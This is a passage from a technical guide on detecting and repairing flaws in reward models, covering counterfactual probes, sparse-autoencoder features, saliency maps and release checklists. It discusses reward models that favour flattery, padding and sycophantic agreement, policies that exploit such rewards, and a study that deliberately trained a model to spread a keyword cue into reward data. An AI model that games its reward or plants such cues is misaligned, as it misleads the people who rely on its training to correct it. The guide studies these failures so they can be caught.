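### Repairing the reward with rewritten comparisons

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training comparisons in which neither reply had the attribute, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply, and kept the original winner. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each attribute. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary comparisons. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the altered reply fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

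| Attribute | Change in how often reward models prefer it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For flattery and structure, the reward models hadn't overvalued the attribute before the repair, which seems to have overcorrected them. In every new pair, the winner was the better reply and lacked the attribute. Such pairs teach the model to lower the attribute's weight but not how far to lower it, just as too many dominance pairs distort exchange rates. A team should repair only the attributes that a probe has shown to be wrong, then repeat the probe.

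Average scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, barely changed. Correcting for length, jargon and vagueness together lowered them by about 0.9%. The repaired model still needs its own trial optimisation.

### Finding attributes nobody listed

All the probes so far start from an attribute that someone thought to name. Three recent methods search for candidates automatically.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one reply above another. They first trained it to imitate explanations that GPT-4o, a larger model, had written for 4,825 pairs of replies. It then proposed several reasons, such as "restates the question before answering", for each of 4,000 more pairs. To test each reason, another language model added the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removed it from the higher-scoring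 one. A reason passed if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it. They then trained the explainer further, favouring reasons that passed.

On 300 new pairs, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's reasons passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o's own proposals passed 35% to 38% of the time, and reasons from an older method with a fixed list of attributes passed 19% to 23%. By the researchers' test, more than half of even the best explainer's reasons are false alarms. The test is also lenient, because any movement in the expected direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the reasons would pass.

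He and colleagues also compare each original with a single rewrite, without RATE's correction. In one of their examples, the proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to replies that put a direct answer before any context. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the original reply contradicts itself by suggesting that cattle have wings. The edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The new sentence also supplied a clear and correct answer, which may explain the whole increase.

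To look for harmful preferences, He and colleagues kept only reasons that passed both ways on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. For a reward model built on Mistral 7B, this left six patterns:

- padding
- formal or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details
- straying into neighbouring topics
- assertive phrasing
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

A broader list of the same model's preferences includes both plain answers without digressions and added background. Each preference might hold on only some prompts, so a team would need to test each one within groups of prompts.

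He and colleagues also used the patterns to make corrective training pairs, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Training on these pairs raised the Mistral-based model's score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary comparison data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered patterns account for less than a third of the gain.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches the data before testing any model. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for more than three bullet points. UNMASK runs each check on every example and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. For a trained classifier, another language model then removes the pattern from some examples while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure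 whether the classifier's prediction changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried the full method on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that judge whether one sentence implies another. It reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten, of which the editing test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The pattern with the strongest association in the data failed the test for both models. In that pattern, one sentence had a word like "always" and the other had a word like "never", and the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher. They conclude that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true, but this case is poor evidence for it, because the test had only 27 distinct examples and the estimated effect was as large as some that passed with more data.

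Film reviews are a clearer example of false alarms. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels, but removing them hardly changed the classifier's predictions. None of the five patterns tested on one dataset or the eight tested on another passed. Sentiment words are also legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion, so a model that used them wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

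Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on the comparisons in *RewardBench 2*, without testing a reward model. On questions testing whether a reply stays on topic, replies of more than 300 words had over six times the odds of being rejected. In mathematics, a stock phrase offering to solve the problem step by step was far more common in correct replies. On questions with several right answers, replies that named a Hogwarts house from the Harry Potter books had 3.6 times the odds of being correct. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to the topic of particular questions, not a general bias. On safety questions, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the preferred reply, but refusing is often the right response there.

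These associations describe what a reward model could learn from similar data, so a team would do better to run the search on its own training comparisons and test the results with double rewrites. The search detects only what a short program can check, which excludes false statements. It found nothing among 95 candidates for precise instructions, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that this could mean either that the data contain no shortcuts or that their code can't express them.

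Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, present a method called REFORM that searches for replies the reward model scores wrongly, without naming an attribute at all. To find good replies with low scores, they start from a language model trained to write the kind of reply people prefer. At each step they take its most probable next tokens and choose the token t with the smallest value of

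r(x, reply so far + t) − α log π(t)

where r is the reward, π(t) is the probability the language model gives the token and α controls how much fluency counts. (Their printed formula adds the last term. With a positive α, that would favour improbable tokens, so the plus sign is presumably a slip.) To find bad replies with high scores, they use a language model trained on reversed labels and choose tokens that raise the reward. They keep a good reply if it scores below the original rejected reply, and a bad one if it scores above the original preferred reply.

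In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of comparisons about helpfulness and harm, REFORM found good replies that the reward model had scored wrongly more effectively than random edits or prompts based on known attributes. For bad replies, it did about as well as those methods but covered fewer cases. Searching from only 5% of the training comparisons and adding the failures to the training data made the reward model more robust to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

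Some of these failures are probably false alarms. A language model trained to write harmless replies and steered towards low rewards may produce something harmless but useless, in which case the low score is right. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini check whether replies still belonged to the intended class, such as harmless ones, and suggest collecting human labels before training on the results. REFORM returns replies without an explanation, so a reviewer has to read them, work out what the wrongly scored ones have in common, and test that attribute on new prompts.

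## Inspecting reward heads, internal features and token scores

All the probes in the last section need replies that a person or program has altered. A team can also read some of the thousands of intermediate numbers that a neural reward model computes before it produces a score, and this doesn't require choosing test pairs. It might reveal an error that nobody thought to test for, such as a positive weight on a feature that responds to invented citations. In most of the examples below, however, people had already found the error by comparing scores and then looked inside the model to explain it.

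### Named heads

ArmoRM, an open reward model with about 8 billion parameters, splits its score into 19 parts with names such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity. Each part comes from its own linear head, and all the heads read the same activations. A small gating network reads the prompt and assigns each head a weight. The reward is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) sᵢ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, gᵢ is the gate's weight on head i and sᵢ is that head's score. The gate can give safety more weight when a request is dangerous, and correctness more weight when the user asks for a calculation. A reviewer can see which heads produced a high reward.

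But a positive gate on "honesty" means only that the reward rises with the honesty score, whatever that score measures. Suppose the people who rated replies for honesty couldn't check facts and treated confident detail as a sign of honesty. The invented numbers below show what could happen.

| Head | Gate | Change in score per useful point | Change in score per false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
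| Helpfulness | 0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Honesty | 0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Total reward | – | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The total equals the reward with the sign error from the running example. Both gates are positive and both labels name something desirable, so a reviewer who read only the gates would approve it. To find the true weight on false statements, the reviewer has to test how much a false statement changes each head's score, multiply each change by that head's gate, and add the results.

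An informal audit of ArmoRM in 2026 tested five heads on replies that people had rated separately for each attribute. It paired replies that differed clearly on one attribute and little on the others. The verbosity head ranked 95% of its 200 pairs correctly, but the helpfulness head ranked only 67% of its 200 correctly. The safety and harmlessness heads did slightly better than the helpfulness head on the helpfulness pairs (71%), although the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

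The same audit found that the helpfulness head agreed with only 43% of labels in a sample of Anthropic's published comparisons. Agreement below 50% can indicate a sign error, but a sound helpfulness head could also score that low on comparisons where judges chose the less harmful reply, as they did in part of this dataset. When someone asks for help with a crime, for example, the more helpful reply should lose.

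Across the sample, the helpfulness and correctness scores also correlated at 0.94, and safety and honesty at 0.86, even though the heads' weight vectors are nearly at right angles. The covariance of two linear scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Vectors at right angles therefore always give uncorrelated scores only if the activations vary equally and independently in every direction, which they don't.

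The audit scored pairs, so it was itself a behavioural test, and it found no sign error that ordinary tests had missed. Named heads are more useful for locating a known fault. For example, if adding a false statement raises the reward, a team can see which head's score went up.

### Sparse features

Most reward models have a single head, and it reads activations in which each number responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses those activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. If x is the list of activations at some layer, then

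z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc produces the longer list, and TopK keeps its k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec then rebuilds the activations as x̂, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Because only k entries can be active at once, each entry, which researchers call a feature, tends to specialise in a recognisable pattern.

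Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around this idea. They trained an autoencoder on activations from halfway up a Llama model, discarded the layers above, froze the encoder and gave each feature a single weight:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ

They then trained these weights and the layers below the encoder on about 80,000 comparisons, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The larger version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which can be active for any one reply. An active feature has a positive value, so its weight has the same sign as its effect on the reward.

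To find out what the features respond to, Zhang and colleagues collected the passages that activated each one and had GPT-4o describe them. They publish ten examples.

| Feature | GPT-4o's description, shortened | Weight × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| 36785 | Guidance and support | +3.60 |
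| 57250 | Numerical problem-solving | +3.51 |
| 30565 | Instructions for illegal acts | −5.46 |
| 11941 | Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive content | −8.28 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |

Most people would expect these signs. But the examples were chosen to illustrate features that go with or against human preferences, so they give little indication of how many of the other 65,526 have the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues report no feature with a wrong sign. A reviewer would need a list of influential features whose signs contradict the team's expectations.

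The ratios of these weights also don't give exchange rates, because features differ in their typical activation, just as named attributes differ in their units. The team should multiply each weight by its feature's typical activation and compare the products.

Multiplying a feature's weight wᵢ by a constant c changes the reward by (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ, which is zero for every reply where the feature is inactive. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with the feature most closely associated with safe replies, rewards rose for the correct replies to safety questions in *RewardBench 2* and hardly changed elsewhere. They show this only as a plot of the reward distributions, so it's unclear whether the edit improved any rankings. Setting a suspect feature's weight to zero and reading the replies whose scores change most would still be a quick way to see what that feature does.

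SARM's readable weights did not reduce its accuracy. With 4.3 billion parameters, it scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with 7.5 billion and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Most of its lead over the Skywork model came from questions with several right answers, and it did slightly worse on factual ones (68.5 against 69.7). Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores, 85.4 and 89.4, for two newer conventional models.

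### How far to trust a description

The sign of a feature's weight is useful only if the feature's description is accurate, and SARM's published examples give some reason to doubt the descriptions. One of the passages for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If that line reliably activates the feature, a language model could raise its reward by ending every reply with a polite offer of help. The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The passages for "risk-taking and consequences" mostly encourage crime, but they also mention prison and fines. If sincere warnings about prison also activate the feature, its negative weight would lower the reward for those warnings.

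SARM's training could also change what a feature means. The encoder is frozen, but the layers below it aren't, so they can learn to activate a well-rewarded feature whenever a reply contains something the judges liked. The feature would then respond to something else while its weight kept the right sign, as with the mislabelled honesty head. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by describing the features after training, but the passages they used came from a single benchmark.

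Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied sparse autoencoders to conventional reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They ranked 16,384 features by how differently each responded to preferred and rejected replies:

s = (h₊ − h₋) / (h₊ + h₋ + C)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the feature's total activation over preferred and rejected replies. C, the average of h₊ + h₋ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features' relevance to safety from 1 to 5. In a random sample of 500 features, its ratings matched people's exactly for more than 80% and never differed by more than 2 points.

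That is good agreement about relevance, but not about direction. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, had s = 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in preferred replies as in rejected ones. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. The feature more likely responds to the subject, including in replies that refuse or object to it. If the description is literally correct, however, the reward model favours harmful text, which would be an alarming sign error. A reviewer could determine which explanation is right by scoring a refusal and a compliant reply to the same request.

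Shi and colleagues had more success using features to clean the data. They selected 32 safety features, used them to score every comparison, removed the 4% that seemed least consistent with safe behaviour and retrained. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with 3 billion. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%. The smaller model's gain is about 14 of 740 test pairs, and removing more data didn't help further. Shi and colleagues did not use the features to find a wrong sign in a finished model.

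Confounding can easily mislead any method that looks for features separating good replies from bad ones, as Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an autoencoder on the activations that 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems produced in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model rather than a reward model. They measured the separation between the two groups with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.79 on the features selected as most discriminating and 0.005 on all 16,384 features.

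Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the selected features mostly track whether a solution is complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward attempts, against 69% of the others, and the high-reward attempts were typically more than twice as long. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUROC of 0.70. A text classifier that was not given the activations reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out data. The features may also reflect other surface differences, since the text classifier did about as well when they removed the cues to completeness. A team should measure how well such simple cues separate its preferred replies from its rejected ones before it gives any feature a label such as "good reasoning".

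### Probes for a known bias

An autoencoder finds features without being told what to look for. A linear probe starts from a named attribute and finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to it. Fein and colleagues built probes from pairs of texts, such as an answer stated directly and the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure". They averaged the final-layer activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction p. They could then remove that direction from the activations h of any new reply:

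h_new = h − (pᵀh)p

With a linear reward head, the probe's sign is easy to read, but it isn't new information. If w is the head's weight vector,

average score of group 1 − average score of group 2 = wᵀ(h̄₁ − h̄₂)

where h̄₁ and h̄₂ are the two groups' average activations. The right-hand side has the same sign as wᵀp. The reward therefore rises along the probe's direction exactly when the first group of texts scores higher on average, which a team could learn by scoring the texts. A probe of this kind can't find a wrong sign that a behavioural test on the same texts would miss. It does make the difference removable, because deleting p sets the average gap between the two groups to zero.

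Fein and colleagues first measured each bias by comparing scores, then tried to remove it. To test for length bias, they gave five reward models a wrong answer and a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. The correct answer was either concise or about three times as long. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Wordy correct answer, after edit |
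|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and rewards only length. The four newer models are biased against length, and sometimes score a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. If a team assumes its reward model favors long answers and adds a length penalty, it could make this error worse.

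A length correction learned from mathematics can also have unwanted effects elsewhere. AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores on *RewardBench 2* already rose with response length (a rank correlation of 0.37), and the edit that removed most of its penalty on wordy solutions raised the correlation to 0.44.

Deleting the direction largely removed the penalty for expressing doubt. Before the edit, hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the change was less than 4 points for every model. The edit also preserved a useful difference between questions the model could answer and those it couldn't. On a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one almost every time. After the edit, it did so 65% of the time on questions it could otherwise answer, but only 34% of the time on those it couldn't. A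 similar edit reduced some models' preference for answers in a particular position in a list.

Removing a direction didn't work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions the reward models ranked correctly and added an answer suggested by the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. This makes sense because whether agreement should raise or lower a reply's score depends on whether the user is right, so no single weight on agreement can be correct.

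Fein and colleagues also found that scores correlate with how typical a reply is of a particular language model's style. The correlations average only about 0.1 in size but reach 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. They class this bias, like sycophancy, as too complex for a simple edit to fix. Their division into simple and complex biases reflects what this edit could fix, so a different probe, or one built from better examples, might still remove a bias that this edit left in place.

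The edits had little effect on general accuracy. Average scores on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and didn't change after the edit for doubt. But the statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so a team should set a stricter limit for its own model.

### Saliency maps

An older method uses saliency maps to show which parts of the input the score depends on. A saliency map gives the size of the reward's gradient at each input, meaning how much the reward would change if that input changed slightly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) write that *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* is, to their knowledge, the first work to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They fitted networks directly to the true reward instead of using comparisons, which should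 have made the task easier.

In one grid world, an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The learned reward model received two images, one from before each move and one from after. A correct rule needs the first image to locate the goal, because the agent hides the goal when it arrives. The saliency map showed that the model made little use of the first image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to output 0 whenever a goal was visible in the second image and 1 otherwise. That rule matches the true reward as long as the only way to hide a goal is to stand on it.

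They then made images by hand to test the guess.

| Image after the move | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Agent on one of two goals | 1 | About 0 |
| Agent on a goal, with many others visible | 1 | Below 0 |

The reward falls as more goals come into view, which is a sign error. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to finding a sign error by looking inside the model before any behavioural test revealed it. However, the map showed only that the network ignored the first image, and it took the hand-made images to show that the reward had the wrong sign. Scoring a scene with two goals would have revealed the same fault.

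The error also did little harm in the worlds Michaud and colleagues tried. With two goals on the grid, an agent trained on the learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still hid that goal. They point out that the reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed every goal when touched, since the agent would head for that object.

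Saliency can also exaggerate a problem. In Seaquest, an Atari game, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display in the image. Removing the display made the reward much noisier, yet an agent trained on it still earned 540 points, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the two agents earned 712 and 1,746 points. A saliency map doesn't distinguish some large changes in a reward that leave behaviour the same, such as multiplying it by a positive constant, from changes that affect behaviour, such as swapping the scores of the two best outcomes. Tien and colleagues later drew saliency maps for the reaching arm described earlier.

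Michaud and colleagues also warn that these methods could create a false sense of security, because they can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to. The same applies to features and probes. A saliency map that shows no problems covers only the inputs it was computed for.

### Scoring every one-word reply

If replies are short enough, researchers can score all of them instead of choosing which to test. Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Nine of the ten models were in the top 20 on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

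Two models from the same developer scored words very differently. The one built on Gemma scored "love" and its variants highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both models also ranked some words that simply name groups of people near the bottom, including "blacks" for the Gemma model and "homosexuals" for the Llama model.

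To check whether people's rankings were similar, Christian and colleagues used a website where volunteers choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. Among roughly 7,500 topics, people ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers aren't a representative sample, and the models were given a slightly different question, but a gap that large is still hard to dismiss. ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first, and another model ranked "Sports bra" first. Overall, the models' rankings correlated at 0.29 with people's and at 0.55 with one another's.

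A low score for a group's name could mean that the reward model treats the group as bad, or that it penalises any mention of it. Asking for the worst thing ever, as well as the greatest, helps to tell these apart. A low score is the right one for the name in answer to "worst", but a model that treats the group as bad would be expected to give a high one. Christian and colleagues searched for the two- and three-token replies that one Gemma model scored lowest, and "Jews" appeared in the results for both the greatest and the worst thing. That suggests the model penalises the mention itself. They think the cause may be training data in which such words appear mostly in rejected, unsafe replies, which would be another case of confounding. Training on such a reward could teach a language model to avoid mentioning these groups even in a history lesson.

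The search also found that more common words tended to score higher, and for some models this remained true after accounting for how positive the words were. A word's frequency shouldn't affect its value as an answer, and few teams would think to list it as an attribute.

Of the methods in this section, exhaustive scoring has the strongest evidence of finding something that standard tests missed. Nobody had to suspect a particular word beforehand, and the models tested had scored well on a public benchmark. But it is still a behavioural test, because it uses only the final scores, and it covers replies far shorter than those a reward model normally judges. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how these patterns affect training, so a team that finds a suspicious word should put it into full replies and test those.

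### Preferences inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, investigated where the split between love and freedom comes from. The researchers used a psychologists' list of 263 words about either agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". They had reward models rank these words as answers to 54 prompts. When the prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

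The same split exists in the language models before any reward training. Because training under a KL penalty of strength β reweights replies by e^(r/β), as described earlier, any two language models can be treated as the start and end of such training. The reward that would turn the first into the second is

r(x, y) = β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities the two models give the reply. This ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Going from Gemma to Llama, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom", and the lowest was "Love", apart from a pair of formatting asterisks. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tried.

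They then trained their own reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings but different base models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. A pair of models from another team still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

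Most people value both freedom and love, so either preference is closer to a tradeoff that nobody chose than to a sign error. Checking the comparisons for confounding cannot reveal it, because the comparisons were the same for every base model. A team that refits an approved reward on a new base model should therefore measure the reward's exchange rates again, even if no labels have changed.

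## Combining the checks, repairing a failed model and deciding on release

No single check finds every kind of error, so a team has to combine several. In the table, a missing attribute is one that affects an outcome's value but isn't on the team's list. "Could" means that whether the check finds the error depends on the condition given.

| Check | Sign error everywhere | Sign error in one context | Implausible exchange rate | Missing attribute | Error only outside the training data |
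|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Could, if enough pairs separate the attributes | Could, if the team scores that context separately | Could, if enough pairs turn on that tradeoff | Cannot, because the effect looks like judge noise | Cannot, because the pairs come from the same source |
| Reading weights and exchange rates | Catches it in a linear reward | Could, if estimated for that context | Catches it, given a stated range | Could, if it distorts a listed weight | Could in a linear reward, whose weights apply everywhere |
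| Comparing free and constrained fits | Catches it, because the bound holds the weight at zero | Could, if the constraint applies within that context | Could, if the constraint limits the ratio | Could, if the constraint makes the fit much worse | Could, if a proof covers every input |
| Dominance pairs | Catches it, with pairs that change only that attribute | Could, if pairs come from that context | Cannot, because no pair involves a tradeoff | Could, if judges prefer the supposedly worse outcome | Could, if the team builds extreme pairs |
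| Counterfactual probes | Catches it, given clean rewrites | Could, with enough prompts from that context | Catches it, by comparing two probes | Could, if an automated search proposes it | Could, if the team probes unusual replies |
| Inspecting internals | Could, if feature descriptions are right | Could, if someone examines that context | Could, but only roughly, because features have no natural units | Could, if an unlisted feature has a large weight | Could, if it suggests a rule that fails elsewhere |
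| Trial optimisation | Could, if someone measures the attribute | Could, if the prompts include that context | Could, but it may look like a sign error | Could, if people read the top replies | Could, if the trial is long enough |

A reward can pass one of these checks and fail another. The reward with weights of +0.6 and −0.05 passes every dominance pair but has the wrong exchange rate. A bug that reverses every sign leaves the exchange rate correct but makes the reward fail every dominance pair. The reward that favoured false statements only on medical questions can pass both checks if nobody tests medical prompts.

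Two rewards can agree on which replies are acceptable and still train different behaviour. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained language models against Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. One reward was 1 minus that probability. The other was 1 if the probability was below a half and 0 otherwise, so both rewards scored the same replies above a half. According to the main reference judge, harmful replies that Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs with the probability reward and more common in both runs with the yes-or-no reward.

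### When a probe and a trial disagree

The sharpest conflict between two checks comes from Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a language model to write two kinds of reply, about equally often, when a prompt contained the words "can you". The good replies repeatedly mentioned "AI". The bad ones were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

They then tested four reward models unrelated to this language model. In a paired probe, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one that mentioned "AI" frequently and one that didn't. Each reward model scored the answer with frequent mentions higher in only 13% to 30% of pairs. Yet in best-of-n selection, replies that mentioned "AI" got higher average scores, and their share of the selected replies grew with n.

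| Reward model | Probe, with "AI" | Probe, without "AI" | Selection, with "AI" | Selection, without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 3.18 | 7.70 | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 8.96 | 10.53 | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 2.75 | 3.11 | 2.44 | 1.42 |

Both results are correct because only the probe holds quality roughly fixed. For the Skywork model, the keyword lowers the score by about 4.5 points in the probe, but replies with it score 31.1 points higher in selection. If the two effects add, the better quality of those replies raises their scores by about 35.6 points.

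The reward models therefore have the right sign, so the team should start by changing what the language model writes, not by reversing or enlarging the penalty on the keyword. The language model needs to produce good replies without the keyword so that they are available to select. In general, a failed probe suggests a problem with the reward. If the probe passes but the trial still fails, the problem is probably in the policy.

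The same language model can also cause a real sign error. Hahm and colleagues fitted a reward model to comparisons of its replies, labelled by GPT-4.1. The reward model scored the version with the keyword higher in 77% of paired probes, whereas GPT-4.1 chose the version without it in 79% of a similar set of pairs. The cause is again confounding. Mixing only 5% of such comparisons into ordinary data spread the keyword about as much as the original dataset did. Three reward-model designs meant to resist spurious cues still scored the keyword version higher in 63% to 97% of pairs. Hahm and colleagues built the correlation deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training.

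### An order of work

Checks that take little time and compute should come first, since a training run is pointless if the reward model fails them. The sample sizes below follow from the calculations in earlier sections and are starting points, not an accepted standard.

For a linear reward with about ten attributes:

1. Write the sheet of expected signs and exchange rates, with a pass mark for every later step.
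2. Collect about 240 comparisons if the smallest weight that matters is 0.3 after standardising. For an attribute that correlates strongly with another, write 240 pairs that vary it alone by one standard deviation.
3. Fit the reward with and without constraints, and run 1,000 bootstrap draws. A reasonable pass mark is the right sign in 99% of draws and an acceptable exchange rate in 95%.
4. Score one dominance pair per attribute and about 20 whole outcomes with an obvious order, using the code that training will use. Allow no failures.
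5. Optimise against the reward and examine the 50 highest-scoring outcomes.

For a text reward model:

1. Write the same sheet, name the important groups of prompts, and set aside several batches of test pairs that nobody will look at yet.
2. Label the main attributes in about 500 training comparisons and look for attributes that rarely vary separately.
3. Measure accuracy on 500 ordinary held-out pairs and 100 that separate the confounded attributes.
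4. Score 300 dominance pairs for each severe attribute and allow no failures.
5. Run double-rewrite probes on 100 to 500 replies for each attribute in each group of prompts.
6. Select the best of 16 replies to 1,000 prompts and read the highest-scoring ones.
7. Train a new policy for at least as long as the real run. Have two people label a sample from the end, as Lee and colleagues did with 200 replies.

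A text reward model may face 30 or more separate tests, and the right correction for multiple tests depends on what the team wants to claim. If the team is searching for faults and runs 30 tests at the 5% level, a sound reward model has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by 30 lowers that chance to at most 5%, but roughly doubles the sample needed to find a real fault of a given size.

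Approval, by contrast, needs no correction for multiple tests if the team releases the reward only when all 30 tests show the right sign at the 5% level. A reward with even one wrong sign then has at most a 5% chance of approval. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing a sound attribute and the tests are independent, a sound reward passes all 30 only about once in 800 attempts. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 84 rewritten replies per attribute instead of 25, if each attribute moves the score by half a standard deviation.

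Lee and colleagues' rule for a trial run is a good example of a pass mark because it allows for an unclear result. They compare how often the judge confidently passes harmful replies early and late in training. The judge passes if the whole 95% interval for the change is below zero and fails if it is all above zero. If the interval includes zero, people examine the replies. But Lee and colleagues fixed only their confidence threshold in advance and derived this rule from their results, so their own runs aren't an independent test of it.

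### Choosing a repair

The repair should depend on why the model failed.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes rarely vary separately | Collect comparisons that separate them | Written pairs may not resemble real replies |
| An attribute is missing, or too broad to have one sign | Add it or redefine it | The new weight needs its own data |
| The sign is certain but data are scarce | Constrain the weight | The error may move to an unconstrained attribute |
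| A text reward model responds to a surface cue | Add rewritten comparisons | The correction may overshoot, as it did for flattery and lists |
| There is no time to retrain | Edit the trained model | The edit may remove a justified preference |

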